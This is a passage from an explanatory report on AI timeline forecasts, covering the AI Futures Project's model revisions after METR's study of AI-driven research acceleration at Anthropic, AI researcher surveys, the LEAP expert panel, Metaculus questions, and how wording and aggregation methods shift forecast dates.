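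Nobody knows the right values for most of the parameters, so each author gives a range for every one. The computer draws a value from each range, runs the loop forward and records when each milestone arrives. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of dates for each milestone. A milestone's median is the date by which half the runs have reached it.

The distributions had a very long upper tail. In Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the automation of coding, the hazard rate averaged about 11% a year between the 10% date and the median, but only 3% between the median and the 90% date of 2085.

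### Revisions from 2025 to August 2026

The group's dates moved later and then earlier. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. By the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project and usually has its earliest dates, had a median of late 2029 for the Automated Coder.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened and found that quantitative progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

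By April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that they switched to METR's new task set and added recent models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

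The shorter doubling time probably mattered more than the lower threshold. In a simple extrapolation, the lower threshold removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Cutting 1.5 months from each of the roughly nine remaining doublings removes more than a year.

In August the dates moved only slightly, but the authors found a method they preferred to METR's time horizon. They estimated how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it, subtracted 1, and extrapolated the result. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast, the result is 0.5. Doubling that number once makes them twice as fast, and doubling it again makes them three times as fast. The authors extended this trend to the speed-up they would expect from an Automated Coder. They also tried a similar method with AI companies' revenue.

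### The update of 10 November

METR then published evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI development. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimated that the models were improving "around twice" as fast, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

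Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. (Taking 80% of a doubling gives a similar figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7.) That put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* and well ahead of their own model. Even under Kokotajlo's August distribution, their most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

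According to the paper, making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because employees still need computing power for their experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, researchers must work seven times as fast to make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast.

They then ran the model again with the same parameter ranges and threw out every run that did not match METR's estimate. Fewer than 4% of runs from Kokotajlo's August distribution would have reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November. In the runs that matched, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. In a typical matching run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

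Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates, because most of the runs that had reached 1.7 by November were growing faster than a rise from 1.2 in May would imply.

The group also tried simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
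| Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up of software research per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simplified model, assuming a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

These methods are less independent than they look in the table. Several depend on figures from one company over about one year, so an error in those figures would affect all of those methods in the same direction.

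February 2027 also deserves less weight than the other dates. Filtering is appropriate if the model is sound and an unlikely outcome has occurred, but the model gave the speed-up less than a 4% chance, so the model itself may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster initially saw a 20% chance that the model was wrong in a way that put the speed-up's probability at 4% when it should have been 40%. After seeing the speed-up, they should be about 70% sure that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

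Their overall forecasts, which combine these results with their own judgment, are later than the filtered model's. All of them think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had been the most bullish, giving an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

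### Do the tests resemble real work?

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score most of them, while real jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. In its studies, AI agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work.

The gap may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with OpenAI and Google data on the work AI does inside those companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

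One reply is that the trend in AI ability matters more than its current level. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points. A constant 33-fold gap between tests and real work is about five doublings. If ability doubles every four months, AI would reach any given level on real work about 20 months after reaching it on the tests. That would be a serious delay for someone forecasting 2027, but it would not move the date by decades.

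This reply fails if the gap keeps growing, and Naam finds that it is growing. At OpenAI, the real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. But Naam had to estimate the benchmark horizons from the combined capability index, because METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* found a much smaller gap at 50% reliability. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, and the gap did not seem to be growing quickly.

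The same article estimates that horizons are around twenty times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. AI's horizon therefore varies greatly with the kind of work, and a forecast date depends on which kind holds up AI research. A company may automate nearly all its programming and still need people to decide what is worth trying. In METR's November tests, AI was weakest at that kind of judgment.

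### What is causing the acceleration?

The November forecasts also depend on METR being right about Anthropic, which outsiders cannot fully check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR's staff had seen the redacted evidence, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions. But METR also reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who fully trust METR have to allow for a wide range of possibilities.

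Other reasonable ways of analysing the index give an acceleration from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt that AI was the main cause. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the explanation, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power. If Anthropic's computing power for experiments had grown at twice the usual rate, then under Greenblatt's model, that alone would account for a 1.24-fold acceleration.

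By itself this would make little difference, because dividing a twofold acceleration by 1.24 still leaves a 1.6-fold acceleration from AI. Tadepalli's stronger argument concerns how much AI helps each researcher. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported that it made them up to twelve times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its staff about a similar trade, the median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. That implies that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast and that overall progress is only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

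OpenAI's question probably understates the total effect, since GPT-5.2 was already a useful research assistant. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is higher than 1.12. Even so, combining 1.12 with 1.24 gives an acceleration of about 1.4, which matches METR's figure for all developers' models. The published evidence is therefore compatible with a much smaller role for AI than the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used to filter their model.

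Tadepalli also objects to the last step of the forecast. The AI Futures Model treats the move from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts at everything as more AI research. If that move instead requires data from other fields that comes only from slow experience, METR's findings at Anthropic don't show how long it will take.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds METR's conclusion unsurprising because it matches what OpenAI and Anthropic had been reporting about themselves. He also stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. In his later response to the new forecasts, he agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people are changing their forecasts too much. When growth is accelerating, small differences in the acceleration can move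 the predicted date a lot.

This sensitivity makes each guessed parameter hard to defend. Kokotajlo cut a threshold by two-thirds because of one impressive product. Sarma and colleagues, who want independent groups to test such models, point out that the leading benchmarks often become too easy within about two years. However, the forecasters state their assumptions in numbers and publish their changes, so anyone can see that their model failed to predict the November speed-up.

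### What happens if the inputs slow down?

Much of AI's progress has come from companies spending several times more each year on computing power, and that cannot continue for long because budgets, chip production and the supply of good researchers are limited. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and human staff to slow, which would delay progress unless AI made up the difference by automating research.

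Slower growth pushes the median back and spreads the later probability over more years. A forecaster might be unsure how many more doublings of the time horizon transformative AI will require, and give each of the next twenty an equal 4% chance of being the one that is enough. At four months per doubling, transformative AI has a 12% chance of arriving in each calendar year. If spending levels off and a doubling takes eight months, that falls to 6%, even though the forecaster's estimate of the number of doublings required has not changed.

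The same effect helps explain the long tail in Lifland's December forecast. In the runs where the milestone arrives within a few years, AI automates enough research while budgets are still growing fast. In the late runs, AI still can't do this when growth in computing power slows. With fewer chips, researchers can also run fewer experiments, so extra AI programmers help less than they would have earlier. Those runs can take decades to make the same progress that the fast ones make in months.

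## When do AI researchers expect it, and why does the wording of the question matter?

Several groups have asked AI researchers when they expect machines to match people. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the Berkeley research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how AI Impacts asked them.

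### Polls from 2006 to 2023

Early polls were small, and their results depended on the audience. In 2006, at a conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop, 123 attendees voted on the earliest date that machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". In 2009, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave 2045 as the date by which AI had an even chance of doing Nobel-quality research. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes both polls and adds a larger one.

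In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They used the looser definition, which covers only most human professions.

| Group | Replies | Median 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
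| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

Attendees of the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies and strongly influenced the overall median of 2040. The other groups' medians were eight to ten years later. The AGI attendees had chosen to go to a meeting about building AGI, and Müller and Bostrom had hosted it, which probably helps explain why 65% of them answered.

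The median date was 2022 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom left out "never" answers, which 28 people gave for the 90% date. Counting "never" as a very late date would move that median past 2075. It would hardly change the 50% median of 2040, because only seven people ticked "never" for that date.

AI Impacts instead writes to every author it can reach from a fixed list of conferences and journals, and it has kept the main questions almost identical since 2016.

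| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

(AI Impacts ran a further round in 2024. The dates here come from the first three.)

The HLMI date barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months. The obvious explanation is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT during those months. But AI Impacts also drew respondents from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, so a different mix of people may account for some of the change.

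None of these rounds included a question about when transformative AI would arrive. The closest question was about what would follow HLMI. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. Linear interpolation between those answers gives a 50% chance within about sixteen years. This suggests that many researchers expect a long interval between HLMI and the explosive progress that some forecasters associate with it.

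### Why do tasks and occupations get different dates?

AI Impacts assigned the HLMI and full-automation questions at random, and 1,714 people answered the first and 774 the second. Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. With randomly assigned groups this large, chance differences between the groups can't plausibly explain a 69-year gap in their forecasts.

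The questions differ in two ways besides whether they ask about tasks or occupations. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. That could make its date somewhat earlier, but respondents would have to expect an enormous amount of disruption for this to explain a gap of seven decades. It may matter more that AI Impacts asks about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before asking about all of them. Someone who has just thought about what it would take to replace a surgeon may be more aware of the obstacles than someone who has only read the words "every task".

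Another possible explanation is that "all occupations" makes people look for the last job to be automated, while "every task" makes them think of a generally capable machine. No round of the survey distinguishes between these explanations.

The later date, for full automation, is much less well known. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at twenty articles that cite the 2023 results. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and thirteen gave neither. The claim that AI researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s therefore comes partly from which answer later writers chose to repeat.

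### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the wording in a second way. It asked half of the respondents for the years by which the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It gave the other half three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked how likely the event was to happen within each. Adamczewski reports the medians of the raw answers.

| Question in 2023 | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
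|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, by 2043. Those asked to name probabilities for given years gave it only a 30% chance by 2043, and did not reach 50% until 2063. For full automation, the first group's 50% date was 2093. The second group gave only a 10% chance by 2073, so their 50% date must be later than that, but their answers don't show how much later.

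The effect also appears in questions about single jobs. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines could do a retail salesperson's work by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those asked instead to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

One possible reason is that the two formats make different answers easy to give. Someone who doubts that the event will happen can write "5%" next to each of three periods. Asking for the year with a 90% chance only makes sense if there is such a year, so a doubter has to enter a huge number. A few people did, and the mean answer for the year in which full automation reaches a 50% chance was about 784,000 years away, although the median was 70 years.

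These effects are larger than the change between rounds. Switching from years to probabilities moves the HLMI date by two decades, and switching from tasks to occupations moves it by much more, while the date moved by 13 years in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. But AI Impacts used the same mixture of wordings in both rounds, so any bias from the wording should be similar in each. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers brought their dates forward than it is for any particular date.

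### How do three answers become a curve?

To get a single date from both formats, AI Impacts first turns each person's three answers into a full probability distribution. It fits a gamma curve to the three points, adjusting the curve's shape and how far it stretches over time to minimize the squared differences in probability.

A gamma curve fits some respondents' answers closely. If someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, the curve can pass within about half a year of all three points. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can't match every set of three points. Adamczewski found that one respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. In roughly the worst 15% of cases, the curve matched two points well but was far off on the third.

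Adamczewski refitted the answers with more flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. The combined result hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable and the bad ones made little difference among hundreds of others.

AI Impacts then combines the individual curves by averaging everyone's probability for each year. It could instead take the median probability. Suppose three researchers give 2%, 5% and 80% for 2040, and 30%, 95% and 99% for 2100. The average rises from 29% to about 75%, while the median rises from 5% to 95%. Because the median starts lower and ends higher, it produces a narrower distribution. Adamczewski saw this pattern throughout the survey data.

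Averaging dates instead of probabilities would let a few extremely distant dates determine the result. The geometric mean of the odds gives more weight to the difference between a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance, but it also fails here because many respondents wrote 0% or 100%, and a single answer like that can force the combined probability to the same extreme.

Adamczewski also combined the HLMI and full-automation answers with equal weight, on the grounds that they are two wordings of one question.

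| Answers and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, gamma curves, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, flexible curves, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski lists 2110 as the median for full automation, while AI Impacts published 2116.)

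Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from including the full-automation answers. The choice between average and median mainly affects the ends of the distribution. The most extreme case is the year 2843, which appears because a sizeable minority thought full automation almost impossible. Their low probabilities pull down the average for centuries, but stop affecting the median once more than half of the respondents are confident.

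Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and pooling the two questions is also open to doubt. If people give incompatible answers to two versions of a question, the midpoint may not be what anyone believes. The midpoint also depends on giving the versions equal weight, which is a convention. Still, quoting 2047 alone gives the occupation answers no weight, and nobody has shown that they are the mistaken ones.

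The respondents also disagree widely. In the pooled results, a quarter gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Some of that spread is due to wording, since different respondents saw different versions of the question.

### The expert panel of spring 2026

All of those answers are at least three years old. A more recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to follow the same forecasters for three years. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records.

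Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
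- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance, as did the superforecasters. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it happened before 2100. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

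The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Quoting the figure without that condition leaves out the 20% chance that it does not. The overall probability for any date this century is the conditional probability multiplied by 0.8, which gives 40% for 2050.

| By | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
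| 2057 or 2058 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

For the overall chance to be 50%, the conditional chance must be 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' 50% chance by 2050 and 75% chance by 2065, so a straight line between them gives 2057.5. A smooth curve would probably give a slightly earlier date, because the experts' probability per year falls over time. If the superforecasters' later dates are spread in the same way, their overall chance reaches 50% around 2054 or 2055.

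The calculation treats the median answers as if one person had given them all, which can be misleading. For example, three panelists might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, 40% and 100%. If it comes, they give it a 20%, 50% and 90% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own overall chances for 2050 are 16%, 20% and 90%, with a median of 20%. The error disappears if the panelists who doubt AGI most also expect it latest, which is plausible for a real panel. Calculating the exact figure requires each panelist's own pair of answers.

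Even allowing for that, 2057 is oddly late compared with the HLMI date of 2047. The panel's AGI doesn't have to do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and may cost five times as much as a person. In those respects it is an easier target than HLMI, and the panelists had also seen two and a half more years of rapid progress.

Much of the difference comes from the 20% that the panel assigns to dates after 2099 or to "never". AI Impacts' gamma curves always rise to 100% eventually, whereas the institute asked directly whether AGI would come this century. If it does, the experts' median is 2050, close to 2047. The institute's definition also refers to "every" occupation, and asking about occupations produced such late dates in 2023. The panel includes economists and policy specialists, who may expect something different from people who publish at machine learning conferences.

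In the same wave, panelists also made a forecast closer to transformative AI. They divided their probability among the levels AI might reach by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and Level 9 includes agriculture. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to Level 9 and an 11% chance to Level 10, which is comparable to the rise of humans. Their total for an effect at least as great as agriculture's was therefore 35%, compared with 31.5% for superforecasters.

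The table above implies only about a 22% chance of AGI by 2040, so the experts seem to think AI could transform society before most of them would call it AGI. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI allows for this. But some of the difference may come from comparing a mean with medians, because the 35% is a mean, which a few high estimates can raise, and the 22% comes from medians.

### What exactly did the panel predict?

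The institute had trouble with a similar question in the panel's first wave, in 2025. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030 and asked what share of panelists would then choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability, because a panelist who is barely confident that 30% will choose "rapid" and one who is certain of it would both write 30%. A panelist who sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable leap in AI, after which everybody would vote "rapid", has no obvious number to write. The blogger titotal published a detailed account of the error, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

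Critics also objected that even the "slow" description had AI handling about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, which left no suitable option for a panelist who expected less. One of the report's authors replied that the question asked only for the best match, so anyone who expected less could still choose "slow".

The AGI question avoids the first problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, and 80% is a proper answer. But it still concerns what panelists will say. A forecaster who expects a qualifying system in 2045, then five years of argument over whether it qualifies, should answer 2050. The panel's date may therefore be later than the date its members expect the technology to exist, and nobody has measured by how much.

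### Who answers, and can they forecast?

Of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023, 15% took part. That is a respectable rate for a mailing of this size, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. A study of 199 surveys suggests that about 10% respond when the list exceeds 20,000 people, and a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. The 15% may still think differently from the rest. Sarma and colleagues warn that researchers optimistic about the field's potential may be more likely to respond.

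As precautions, AI Impacts mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in its invitation and paid people to take part. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not replied. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to take part as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI earlier. A representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date, which is the opposite of what Sarma and colleagues fear. But such checks cover only traits like location and seniority, and cannot show what the 85% who did not reply believe about AI.

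Surveys that people join because the subject interests them can give very different dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals. Half the group expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

Even a perfect sample would show only what researchers believe, and being good at building AI systems doesn't necessarily make them good at predicting when those systems will arrive. AI Impacts writes that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. The LEAP experts' short-range forecasts from this spring support that caution. They expected the longest 80% time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the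 survey was still open. The experts also expected it to take until 2030 to reach eight hours, while METR's measured doubling times imply late 2026 or early 2027.

Superforecasters have better forecasting records than the experts, and their AGI date is only three years earlier. This is some evidence that the late dates do not come only from experts' inexperience with probabilities. But superforecasters earned those records mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two. They predicted that AI would reach METR's eight-hour mark in 2028, which was closer to the trend than the experts' 2030 but still late.

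## Why do other forecasters' medians run from the 2020s to the 2040s?

Surveys of researchers give dates around the middle of the century or later, while the AI Futures Project expects its milestone in 2027. Most other forecasts fall between the two.

The most quoted date comes from Metaculus, an online platform that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to submit one. In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams on similar questions in a four-month tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the results, along with forecasts by Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters with a particular interest in AI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares several of these groups.

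Individuals publish dates too. Scott Alexander gives a full set of probabilities in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Company leaders usually name a range of years without probabilities. Kanchwala (2026) reports such remarks by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The investor Nathan Benaich ends the predictions in the annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) asks in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* how anyone could score that prediction, since the report does not define AGI.

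| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | 25% | Median | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows development | | 2027 | |
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | | 2027 (single date) | |
| Metaculus, easier question | Second half of 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, no robotics | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |
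| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | | 2027–2028 (range) | |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | | 2028–2029 (range) | |
| Metaculus, main question | Second half of 2026 | Four-part test, including robotics | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |
| Scott Alexander | 2026 | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027 | 2034 | 2045 |
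| Samotsvety | January 2023 | Passes a Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts | before 2030 | about 2042 | about 2083 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | early 2030s | 2047 | |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Full automation of labour | | 2116 | |
| Superforecasters on the expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | | 2047 | |
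| Experts on the same panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | October 2022 | Four-part test, no robotics | | 2046 | |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | October 2022 | Four-part test, no robotics | about 2047 | 2060 | |

Samotsvety's later two dates are straight-line estimates from the probabilities it gave: 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

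Some of these forecasts are old. The main Metaculus median was 2040 when the tournament closed in October 2022, and it is now 2030. A forecaster who has not revisited the question since then could have a median ten years later than the current one, even if they would interpret the newer evidence the same way.

### The Metaculus question

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set the main question in August 2020. It asks when a single software system will be able to do four things:

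- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send text, images and audio, according to the wording reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*;
- direct a robot to assemble a detailed scale model of a car from instructions written for people;
- answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a broad exam-style benchmark, and 90% on average;
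- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The last two are early benchmarks for language models, so the date now depends mainly on the requirements involving the robot and the judges. 80,000 Hours considers the test both too hard and too easy. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so AI could do most remote jobs before it could build the car. But the test doesn't require AI to work on a long project or have a new scientific idea, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

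Old copies of the page, two of them kept by the reference site Longterm Wiki, show how the forecast has moved.

| Date | 25% | Median | 75% | Time until the median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | about 2070 | | about 50 years | 80,000 Hours |
| October 2022 | | 2040 | | about 18 years | Hadshar |
| December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 | 7 years | Metaculus |
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 5 years | Metaculus |
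| October 2025 | | October 2033 | | 8 years | Barnett |
| February 2026 | 2029 | April 2033 | | 7 years | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | | 6½ years | Longterm Wiki |
| Second half of 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | about 4 years | Metaculus |

During 2025 the median moved more than three years later. The AI Futures Project also pushed its dates back that year, and both have since moved earlier. The 2025 shift looks smaller when measured by how long forecasters expected to wait. In October 2025 they expected to wait about eight years, not much longer than in December 2024. The expected wait had dropped briefly to five years in early 2025.

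The forecast has also become narrower. In late October 2025, the main question's middle 50% ran from October 2028 to June 2045, a span of almost 17 years, according to the page for the easier question, which Anthony (2020) set. The span is now eight and a half years.

### Different milestones

At a briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, also quotes him describing AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Someone could agree with Brockman about Astra's abilities and still forecast 2030 on Metaculus because they define AGI differently.

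The choice of definition shifts a forecast more when the forecaster expects AI to improve slowly. Metaculus's dates for its easier and harder tests are only about three years apart. The gap was much larger among the superforecasters of 2022. They expected AI to pass a four-part test, with a video game in place of the robot, by 2060. They gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050, and a 74.8% chance that he would by 2100, which puts the median around 2077. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or transform the economy as profoundly, would exist by 2070. Their date was therefore about 17 years later for Bostrom's affirmation than for the four-part test, and probably several decades later for full substitution.

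The robotics requirement may account for most of the three years between Metaculus's median dates for weakly general AI and for a system that can assemble a model car. Forecasters there expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to September 2027, the median for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the system that can assemble the car. Adding medians gives only an approximate date, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, but many forecasters evidently see the main question as one about robotics.

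### Whether current methods are enough

Alexander's median is 2034, but he puts a 25% chance on AGI arriving after 2045. He thinks AI progress could stall for several reasons. There is less training data at the top of the human range than at the bottom. AI might need to learn continuously from experience, and written notes might be a poor substitute for memory. Growth in the world's computing power might also slow around 2028, which might slow improvements in algorithms too.

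A forecaster's confidence in current methods can move the median by almost two decades. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2028 through 2034 if current methods are enough to reach it, and at any time in the following forty years if they are not. A forecaster who gives current methods an 80% chance of being enough has a median in mid-2032, while a sceptic who gives them a 20% chance has a median of 2050, even though the two agree about what would happen in each case. The sceptic must still accept about a one-in-eight chance of AGI by mid-2032.

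### AI speeding up AI research

Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his model, and he doubts that anybody knows how large the effect will be. A given speed-up takes more years off a long forecast than a short one. If progress stayed at the 1.7-fold pace that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report on Anthropic, AGI that was otherwise five years away would arrive in about three, and AGI that was twenty years away would arrive in about twelve. If the speed-up keeps growing, as the AI Futures Project expects, it could remove most of the wait in either case.

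### How fast AI spreads through the economy

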